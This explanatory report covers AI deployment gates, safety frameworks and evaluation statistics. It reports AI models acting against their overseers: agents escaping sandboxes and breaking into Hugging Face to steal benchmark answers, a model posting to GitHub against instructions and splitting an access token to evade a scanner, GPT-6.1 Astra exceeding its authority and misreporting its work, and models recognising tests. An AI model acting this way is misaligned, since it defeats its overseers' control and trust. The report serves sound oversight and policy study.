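# Deployment gates for AI systems: graded evaluations, waiting periods and tests of completion

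## What a deployment gate is and the two ways to open one

A deployment gate is a rule that blocks a wider or riskier use of an AI model until a stated condition holds. The rule can be part of a law, a voluntary agreement with a government, or a company's own safety policy. The condition may be that a set time has passed, such as thirty days since training ended, or that testers have finished an agreed set of evaluations and the model has passed them.

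AI companies at first tested each model shortly before offering it to the public, much as cars go through crash tests and medical devices through clinical trials before they reach customers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a 2025 essay from a non-profit that tests AI models, explains the limits of this comparison. Most of the danger from a faulty car seat falls on the people who buy it, but a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company that built it. By late 2026, much of the argument about gates had moved to the period before release, because companies were using new models to help build the next ones.

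### Four stages of use

Suppose a company is training a large language model called Heron. Heron is a huge file of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts over weeks or months. Every so often the engineers save a copy of the weights, called a **checkpoint**. At this stage only the training team can run Heron, mostly to see how training is going. The main danger is theft, because whoever has the file has the model. METR noted that this risk is harder to reverse than the ones that come later. A company can withdraw a model from sale or tell its staff to stop using it, but someone could still steal the weights as long as they exist. During training, a model might also start to pursue goals its makers never intended.

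Then the company's own staff begin to work with Heron. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define **internal deployment** as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They point out that an internal version may lack the safeguards of the version on sale, and that companies have a strong reason to use it for their most valuable work, which is AI research. OpenAI has already done this. When it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it wrote that its team had used early versions to improve the training of later ones (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*). A checkpoint can therefore be doing research before anyone outside the company knows it exists. If AI models came to do all the research that produces more capable models, the loop would be called recursive self-improvement,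 and several of the proposed gates aim to slow it.

According to METR, an employee could secretly misuse the model at this stage, and an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools and other computers) could sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside machines. In July 2026 the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #178* that models in internal use at OpenAI had repeatedly escaped from their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them. In one instance, a swarm of agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a benchmark. A gate before public release would have come too late to prevent this. Even a rule limiting internal use to testing might have failed, since the agents were trying to get the answers to a test.

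In a **limited release**, chosen outsiders get Heron before everyone else. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this with Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The first release, in April 2026, went to roughly 50 organisations, and on 2 June the company expanded it to about 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). The head start gives defenders time to repair their systems. It also increases the number of people who could misuse the model or lose control of an account, and somebody has to decide who counts as a trusted partner.

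**Public release** makes Heron available to any customer or user, including criminals. The risks are now the familiar ones, such as help with cybercrime or weapons, and they grow with the number of users. The company can still switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published for download. Release also helps oversight by letting outsiders examine the model. In a November 2026 post, *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, Brinton used METR's data on Anthropic and found that the company's internal models were on average ahead of its public ones from late February to late September. During such a gap, the public has no direct experience of what the best models can do.

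A gate can be placed before any of these stages, and its position determines what it can prevent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that by the end of November 2026 Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model (a model among the most capable of its time) and had separately paused the general release of new ones. These two measures have different effects. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that a company that delays a model's public release for extra safety tests can keep building more capable ones in the meantime.

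### Evaluations, safeguards and thresholds

A **capability evaluation** tests what a model can do. Testers might give Heron a copy of a widely used program with known security flaws, ask it to break in, and count how often it succeeds. Measuring Heron's tendency to break in without being asked requires different tests. Mythos worried governments because of its ability, whereas the Hugging Face break-in was alarming because nobody had told the agents to do it.

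**Safeguards** are measures that lower the risk from a model. METR gave the example of image generators, whose developers filter users' prompts, watermark the pictures and train the models to refuse certain requests. Other safeguards protect the weights from theft or monitor what agents do inside the company. Each safeguard suits particular stages. Training Heron to refuse dangerous requests helps against a malicious customer but does very little against someone who has stolen the weights and can train the refusals away.

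A **capability threshold** is a level of ability at which stricter safeguards, or a fresh decision, become necessary. According to Mondaq, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 requires federal agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and set such a threshold. A model above it becomes a "covered frontier model", which the order invites developers to share early with the government.

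A threshold is not a pass mark, but determines whether a gate applies to a model. If Heron scores above a threshold for hacking, it has not failed a test, but it is capable enough for a gate to apply. Opening the gate then requires something else, which may be proof that the safeguards hold or only the passing of some weeks.

### What a clock can do

A **time-based criterion** is met when a fixed period ends, whatever anyone learned in the meantime. A **completion-based criterion** requires that specified evaluations, safeguards or reviews be finished and passed, however long they take. Both are common outside AI. Armed forces, for instance, base promotion partly on years served and partly on qualifications earned.

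Waiting periods come in two kinds, which public discussion often confuses. A newspaper could describe either as "a 30-day review period". A **minimum wait** sets the earliest day the developer may use the model for some purpose, to keep it from rushing the testing. A **review deadline** sets the day by which a reviewer must finish, after which the developer may go ahead, so that a slow reviewer can't delay the developer indefinitely.

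T is the day on which Heron passes the last required evaluation, counted from the start of testing. Under a minimum wait of w days, the gate opens on day w, regardless of T. Under a review deadline of d days, with a reviewer who cannot block deployment, the gate opens on day T or day d, whichever comes first. Under a completion-based criterion, the gate opens on day T, or never if Heron never passes. The table uses 30 days for both w and d.

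| Rule | Testing finishes early, on day 10 | Testing finishes late, on day 45 | Testing finds a serious problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wait of 30 days | The gate stays shut until day 30 | The gate opens on day 30, with tests still running | The gate opens on day 30 anyway; any further delay is the developer's choice |
| Review deadline of 30 days | The gate opens on day 10 | The gate opens on day 30, without the reviewer's answer | The gate stays shut only if the reviewer has the power to block the model and uses it in time |
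| Completion of set evaluations | The gate opens on day 10 | The gate stays shut until day 45 | The gate stays shut until the developer fixes the problem and the model passes |

The middle column matters most for oversight. When testing runs late, a minimum wait and a review deadline both let the model through half-tested, although people propose the first for caution and the second for speed. A developer under a minimum wait gains nothing by rushing the tests. Under a review deadline, a developer who expects bad news has some reason to answer the reviewer's questions slowly, because the model is approved if the reviewer has not objected by day 30. A completion-based criterion removes that incentive but gives developers a reason to press for a short list of easy tests. It also lets a reviewer hold up a harmless model indefinitely by never finishing.

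A model can also complete its tests without passing them. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes how safety testers finished their work on OpenAI's Astra model, found that it could tell it was in a test about half the time, and told the company they could not determine whether it was safe. OpenAI released it. A rule that only required testing would have allowed the release. A completion-based gate therefore needs a pass rule that covers cases where testers can't determine whether a model is safe.

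Real rules mix the types. Anthropic postponed the first main phase of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times reported that the company will wait longer if its progress on safety and security by January is unsatisfactory. This rule combines a date with a completion test that the company assesses itself.

### The question in dispute

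Most of the leading proposals date from the second half of 2026, and several rely on minimum waits. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the blogger annawang (2026) proposes barring a checkpoint from internal use, other than safety testing, for a set number of days. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait between training a new frontier model and using it for research on future ones, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests a much longer wait, under which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training about nine months earlier.

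The June executive order works more like a review deadline. Under it, companies can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other partners get it. Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that many AI companies preferred a shorter period.

Other proposals depend on completion. Anthropic's legislative framework, as summarised in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would require outside testing and let a government agency block a model. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, would set thresholds for the automation of AI research and have companies shift resources to safer work only if one is crossed. Brinton would let companies use a model for their own research only after releasing it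 to the public. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports both approaches, asking for legislation that contains testing requirements and a speed limit.

The proposals differ on whether overseers (a company's safety staff, outside auditors, a government agency) learn more about a model, and keep more control over it, under a fixed waiting period or a list of things to complete. As far as learning goes, the argument for a list is that it specifies what someone must find out, whereas a company could sit through a waiting period and discover nothing. The argument for a waiting period is that some faults take time to appear, and a list can't include a test for a fault nobody has thought of.

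Who controls a gate depends on who has to exercise judgement. AI Futures Project compares the nine-month rule with a regime in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government sets a maximum. It thinks the risk regime would be better if well run, because it would reward companies for choosing safer designs and would not slow them down where there was little danger. But companies would pressure the assessors, a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a firm it disliked, and it would be hard to prove that any given judgement was biased. A model's age is much easier to check. In December 2026, thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* raised a similar doubt about Amodei's testing and reporting requirements. It observed that the major companies already test their models before release and that a company that wanted to could probably game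 a compulsory risk report, so much depends on who audits the reports and who decides whether they are good enough.

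## How evaluations are turned into grades

Suppose that in testing, Heron broke into 31 of 40 practice programs, answered most of a set of questions about dangerous viruses, and completed some tasks that take an engineer a full day but got stuck on others. To determine what the company may do next, someone has to decide, preferably before the tests, which results put a model at which level and what each level requires.

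AI companies publish these decisions in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic wrote the first one in September 2023 and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI. Laws in California, New York and the EU now build on these frameworks. OpenAI (2026) uses a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices correspond to the legal requirements.

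### The companies' scales

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally required the company to have specific safeguards in place if a model reached a capability threshold. According to the public history of the policy that Anthropic (2026) maintains, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) combined a security standard, to prevent theft of the model's weights, with a deployment standard, to keep users from getting help with weapons. The company planned four layers of defence for deployment: checks on who gets special access, instant filters on prompts and answers, slower monitoring for misuse, and a procedure for closing loopholes that users discover. In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up the growth of AI systems.

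In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, saying that two years of experience had taught it about the policy's shortcomings as well as its benefits. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and Risk Reports that estimate the risk from all its deployed models. GovAI thought that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. That may be right, but the change weakens the policy as a gate, because an outsider can check whether a company that reached a rung on a ladder did what it had promised, while a risk estimate depends more on the judgement of whoever writes it. However, since April 2026 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has had the power to request an outside review.

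The new policy still has thresholds, and a model's grade can depend on their wording. Version 3.0 described an AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. Doubling productivity might not double the rate of improvement, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate of improvement. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, also changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

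OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still grades models against two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three risk areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if, in the words of OpenAI's summary, it "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

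The safeguards depend on the risk area. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the 2025 text, found that a High grade in biology requires security controls and, if outsiders will use the model, protection against misuse. A High grade in cybersecurity probably adds protection against the model's own misbehaviour when the company uses it widely in-house. For self-improvement, a High grade requires only security controls, which is odd because a model that speeds up AI research does most of that work inside the company, where it could also sabotage the research. The analysis also noted that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do about a Critical model.

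Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, also links safeguards to "critical capability levels". It adds alert thresholds, which are test results set low enough to give a warning before a model reaches one of these levels.

### When the tests can't settle the grade

In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide what to do about a model that might have reached the Critical grade in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach that grade. It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. No single test score corresponds to either ability. OpenAI combined early results from its Astra model with expert opinion and concluded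 that it could not rule out the Critical grade.

OpenAI then treated Astra as if it were Critical, isolating it from the internet and other systems and pausing any internal work with it that didn't meet the stricter rules. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also began to monitor every use of Astra with tools. If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical grade, which the company had never given to a model before.

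The precaution therefore turned out to be justified. OpenAI had assumed that Astra was capable of serious attacks because it couldn't rule this out, but it was less cautious about whether the model was safe. Astra recognised tests so often that the safety testers later couldn't tell whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. When a company is unsure how capable a model is, it can assign a stricter grade on the scale of abilities, but the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent grade for a model whose intentions are unclear.

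Anthropic's first policy set a margin for error by requiring tests that would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from a dangerous level. In an October 2024 review, the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, and that its methods couldn't predict the margin with confidence. Some tests had also left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A determined user would try both, so a test without them can put a model a grade too low.

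In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whatever the model's grade. This is a sensible response to a threshold that is hard to apply, because the company does much of the work the higher grade requires without having to settle whether the model belongs there.

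OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also ties safeguards to stages of use. It describes separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

### Averages and vetoes

A grade usually combines several results in one of two basic ways. **Compensatory scoring** adds or averages them, so a strong result can offset a weak one, as in a school report. **Non-compensatory scoring** sets a minimum for each, so a single failure blocks the candidate, as in a driving test where a learner fails for running one red light despite otherwise driving perfectly. OpenAI's risk areas work in the second way. Astra would still have been Critical in cybersecurity even if it had been harmless in biology.

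*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes in detail what can go wrong with averages. A global bank's innovation laboratory compared ten agent platforms, which are software that companies use to build and run AI agents. A panel watched demonstrations and marked each platform from 1 to 10 on nine qualities, including planning, memory, use of tools and ease of use. The top platform, H2O.ai, scored 69.2 out of 90, and the bottom one, Squid AI, scored 32.0. Microsoft tied for third despite having the lowest mark for ease of use among the top five.

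The nine marks closely tracked one another. Their Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when scores rise and fall together, was 0.98. Memory and support for technical standards have little to do with each other, so Ali and colleagues suspected a halo effect, in which judges who liked a demonstration marked everything up. An average of nine such marks gives little more information than a single overall impression would. Nobody had tested the platforms' security by attacking them, either.

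For future comparisons, Ali and colleagues propose a procedure called gate-then-score:

1. Judges mark each platform on evidence such as logs and test reports, so that a good presentation counts for less.
2. The buyer runs every platform repeatedly on the same tasks, with the model version, prompts and data fixed. Beforehand, the buyer labels each tool by what it can touch, how much damage it could do and whether anyone could reverse its effects.
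3. The buyer repeats the tasks under attack, for example with instructions to the agent hidden in a document.
4. Each platform faces six pass-or-fail gates. It must act only within its authority, leave a complete record, resist hidden instructions, keep data where it belongs, follow the rules on human approval and reach a minimum reliability. One failure excludes it.
5. The buyer ranks the remaining platforms by their weighted marks, drops any that are too slow or expensive, and tries out the best in a pilot. A new version has to go through the test runs again.

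The following example is invented, because the bank's trial covered only the marking. A bank wants an agent that can make payments, and compares three platforms on planning (weight 0.4), tool use (0.3) and explainability (0.3). The formula (*s* − 1) / 9 converts a mark *s* to a scale from 0 to 1, so a 9.1 for planning becomes 0.9.

| Platform | Planning | Tools | Explainability | Weighted score | Payments outside its authority | Result |
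|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 1 in 200 runs | Excluded |
| Birch | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.73 | None | Chosen |
| Cedar | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 | None | Second |

Alder has the best average by a wide margin, but it once sent money without authority. Ali and colleagues allow no irreversible actions without authority, so Alder is disqualified and Birch wins. If the bank had instead treated authority as a fourth mark, worth a tenth of the total, Alder would have scored 0.995 on it for behaving properly in 199 of 200 runs. The lapse would have lowered its average by only 0.0005, and it would have won easily.

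The reliability gate can be stricter than it looks, because an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9^8). This matters to a bank that runs the agent all day.

Vetoes have a drawback too, because they can block sound platforms. If each of six gates wrongly fails a sound platform 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 26% of sound platforms will fail at least one, and every extra gate raises that share. It makes sense to reserve vetoes for failures that nobody could correct afterwards and to use averages for the rest.

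### Grading the use instead of the model

Several of these gates depend mostly on how the model is deployed. Heron can't make an unauthorised payment if nobody has connected it to a payment system. The same weights could draft letters for a town council or decide which patients a hospital sees first, so a single grade for Heron would be too strict for the letters or too lenient for the hospital.

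*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes grading each use separately. Its AI Deployment Authorisation Score would cover a model together with its data, the actions it can take, the people who supervise it, the means of shutting it down and its purpose, all within one country's law. The score has five parts, each on a scale from 0 to 100: risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control, and how well auditors can trace what happened. For dangerous uses, every part must reach its own minimum, with an allowance for statistical uncertainty. For low-risk office work, a regulator could use a weighted average instead. For national security, control and traceability could take priority.

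Before scoring an application, the system would check that it included all the required evidence. A successful applicant would get a digital certificate with an expiry date and possibly conditions, such as a human veto. For example, the hospital's version of Heron might need a doctor's approval for each decision, while the council's version could run with ordinary logging. The authorities could revoke a certificate after a serious incident.

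The proposal is an outline, and its scoring formula needs work. Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, but the formula approves a use only if its risk score is high enough, which, taken literally, would favour dangerous uses. The scale has to be reversed for risk and for effects on third parties. A harder problem is scoring "alignment" out of 100 in a way that two assessors would agree on.

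The US Department of Defense has long rated new technology on Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from 1 (someone has observed the basic principles) to 9 (the system has worked in real operations). *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that this scale suits hardware better than AI. An AI prototype can reach level 7 by working in a realistic setting and then fail when the weather changes or the enemy uses unfamiliar camouflage. A vision system trained on desert images may be useless in a jungle.

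Browne and Bailey would keep the stages but add five gates. **Alignment** means that the system stays within its orders and the law. **Justified confidence** requires enough testing to support trust in the system, and **governance** requires people and procedures to manage it after delivery. **Data readiness** means that the training and test data suit the mission, and **human readiness** means that the operators know when to rely on the machine and when to ignore it. The required standard depends on the job. A 5% error rate might be tolerable in a system that makes suggestions but unacceptable in one that controls a weapon. They concede that nobody can say exactly how much alignment is enough, so for now the framework helps commanders decide what to examine more than what standard to require.

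The principle of validated deployment applies the same reasoning to the everyday use of AI agents. Agents that are safe on their own can still fail in combination when one passes an error to the next, so whoever deploys them has to test them together. An agent that keeps memories between sessions may also drift from the behaviour testers approved. A grade for a particular use therefore needs renewing more often than a grade for a fixed set of weights.

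### Limits on ability itself

In all these schemes, developers build a model and then grade it. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how capable models may become. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* sets out two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how much smarter than people AI becomes, which can rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that a developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going beyond each successive threshold. The test for the first threshold would mainly be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

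Their preferred yardstick, alongside other evaluations, is **perplexity**, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The higher the probability it gives to the tokens that actually come next, the lower its perplexity. Take a text of two tokens, "cat sat":

Heron assigns "cat" a probability of 1/2 and then "sat" a probability of 1/8. Its log-perplexity is (ln 2 + ln 8) / 2 = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so its perplexity is 4.

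On average, Heron was as unsure as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens.

The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who published the company's figures in a separate essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, has a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 has one of about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models began to show transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. The steps between these values are small. If the logarithms are natural, the values correspond to typical probabilities for the right token of about 37%, 40% and 45%.

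Pachocki's best argument for a limit on perplexity is that models may develop abilities nobody has thought to test. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reported that he expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A limit could stop developers before that range until they had, for example, a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. It would work like any other capability threshold, in that perplexity would determine when the gate applied and better monitoring would let developers pass it.

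Perplexity has serious problems as a measure, and Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists several that Pachocki raised himself. Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near that minimum a tiny improvement could mean a large jump in ability. Step-by-step reasoning, which has made models far more capable, doesn't lower perplexity.

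The last of these may be the most damaging. thezvi observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of the progress in between came from training after the first main phase, which perplexity doesn't measure. If the industry had agreed in 2023 to go no lower than about GPT-4's score, that limit would have done little to slow progress up to GPT-5.2. Perplexity has become more informative since GPT-5.3, when scores began to improve again, but that could change.

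PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported that researchers at Google DeepMind said a low score doesn't prove accuracy, and that Microsoft's AI chief also thought the companies' scores were not directly comparable. Pachocki had not proposed a figure for the first limit, or a date.

A limit that counts only the first main phase of training would also give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without improving its perplexity. It can also teach a model to collect rewards by cheating. OpenAI paused this part of training for two weeks in the summer to strengthen its security and monitoring.

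## What a model must show to pass

A model's grade determines which requirements its developer must meet. A completion-based gate therefore needs a list of requirements, evidence that would satisfy each one, someone to judge the evidence, and a rule for what happens when a model doesn't meet them.

### Who writes the list

At present each developer mostly writes its own requirements. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the company's criteria for choosing which dangers to track. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm must be either instantaneous or impossible to undo. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars. The criteria exclude a harm that builds up slowly and that society could reverse, however large it is. In 2025 the company also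 moved persuasion out of the framework, and it now handles that risk through its rules on how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

Legislators could decide which risks a model must be tested for. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes compulsory outside tests for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be a government agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a release only over those four risks, and the law would have to include protections against political favouritism.

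Outsiders can also grade the lists. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. An assessment can reveal a missing item, but the company still decides whether to add it.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose one item on Heron's list is that it must never try to disable the software that monitors it. Testers give it tasks in which disabling the software would help, and Heron never tries to. How much this proves depends on the number of trials.

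If Heron misbehaves with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The testers want to know how high *p* could be without making their clean record very surprising. The usual convention is to draw the line at 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

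| Clean trials | Failure rate is probably below | Failures this still allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 100 |

The last column matters for a popular model, which may do a million tasks in a day. If the model fails once in *n* trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so testers need roughly 470 trials instead of 300 to support "below 1%".

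OpenAI ran a test of this kind on Astra, the model it graded Critical in cybersecurity. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI turned the hardest tasks from the benchmark involved into "honeypots", which tempt a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI's announcement did not include the number of tests, so it is unclear how low Astra's true rate is. Fifty clean tests would support only a rate below 6%, while 3,000 would support one below 0.1%. Astra still clearly improved on Sol, because a model with Sol's failure rate would have almost no chance of completing even ten tests without a failure.

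OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a larger test. The company simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of its coding agent, Codex. If a kind of misbehaviour never occurs in that many independent trials, its rate is probably below 1 in 18,000. But monitors did flag Astra for serious misbehaviour, about half as often as its predecessor, Sol. The simulation is therefore good evidence that Astra was better than Sol, but not that it was safe.

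The rule of three also assumes that each trial adds new information. Three hundred rewordings of one task may provide little more evidence than a single trial, because a model that handles the first version well will probably handle them all. The tests must also resemble real use, and they don't if Heron can tell when it is being tested and behaves better then.

### Passing on a later attempt

When a model fails, engineers usually train it further and submit a new checkpoint. Gates are supposed to improve models this way, but each resubmission also gives an unsafe model another chance to pass by luck.

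Suppose Heron is unsafe and has a 10% chance of passing the evaluation anyway. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so ten attempts with successive checkpoints give it about a 65% chance of passing at least once. If the company reports only the successful attempt, a regulator will think the evidence is much stronger than it is. Repeated attempts weaken the rule of three in the same way. A model that misbehaves in 1% of tasks has a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without misbehaving, but about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts.

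These figures treat each attempt as independent, which is rarely true. Successive checkpoints come from the same training run and probably share many faults. If they shared all of them and always got the same result, the chance of a wrong pass would still be 10% after ten attempts. Training between attempts can instead raise the chance above the independent estimate. If engineers train Heron on the tests it failed, it may learn to pass them without becoming any safer. If its chance of passing rose from 10% on the first attempt to 20% on the second and so on, reaching 50% on the fifth, it would have an 85% chance of passing at least once in those five attempts. Fixing the faults would also raise the pass rate, so evaluators can't tell from the score alone whether Heron has become safer.

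The best remedy is to use a new test after each failure. OpenAI did something similar when it measured Astra's hacking ability. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of known software flaws, but some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Regulators could also require developers to register every attempt before seeing the result, so that they can't hide failures.

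Once the number of attempts is known, the pass rule can be adjusted for it. If each attempt required about 530 clean trials instead of 300, a model that misbehaves 1% of the time would have no more than a 5% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. That is less than double the testing per attempt, a fairly small increase, but the adjustment depends on the developer being honest about how often it has tried.

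### After a failure

A developer whose model fails can retrain it, add safeguards, narrow its use or shelve it. OpenAI did all of these in 2026.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was built to work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, staff told it to post some results only to Slack, a messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and also posted them on the public site GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked it for using an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two pieces and joined them while the program was running, which kept the scanner from detecting the whole token.

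OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed this behaviour. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, since each step could look harmless by itself. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and staff judged everything the safeguards missed to be low severity, so the company restored limited access. The replay was a reasonable check on the repair, but it reused known failures and so provided little evidence about others. For those, OpenAI relied on limited access and close monitoring.

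OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-6 Astra and narrowed its use. In tests where people or programs tried to trick models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve, so the other protections mattered. The company monitored the model's reasoning and actions, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

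### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model. It had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for how it reported on its work. Engadget reported that the model would use outside tools and services without asking permission and was not honest with testers about what it had and hadn't done.

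Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) reported that the model had become worse in both areas. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding what the company calls laziness, or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. If OpenAI had averaged the two qualities, this gain might have made up for the overreach, but the company treated the overreach as a reason to stop.

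Jain called the standard for models that go to users "extremely high" but gave no figure for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the previous model, gives an idea of what such a standard covers. Tests included checks on whether that model accepted an automated reviewer's refusal, obeyed warnings and avoided honeypots, and whether it deceived users about coding work or a broken search tool.

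OpenAI did release a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*, Sol failed less often than its predecessor in tests of whether it was honest about broken search tools, respected explicit restrictions and avoided unauthorised actions. The different outcomes for two models of the same generation suggest that the test results affected the decision.

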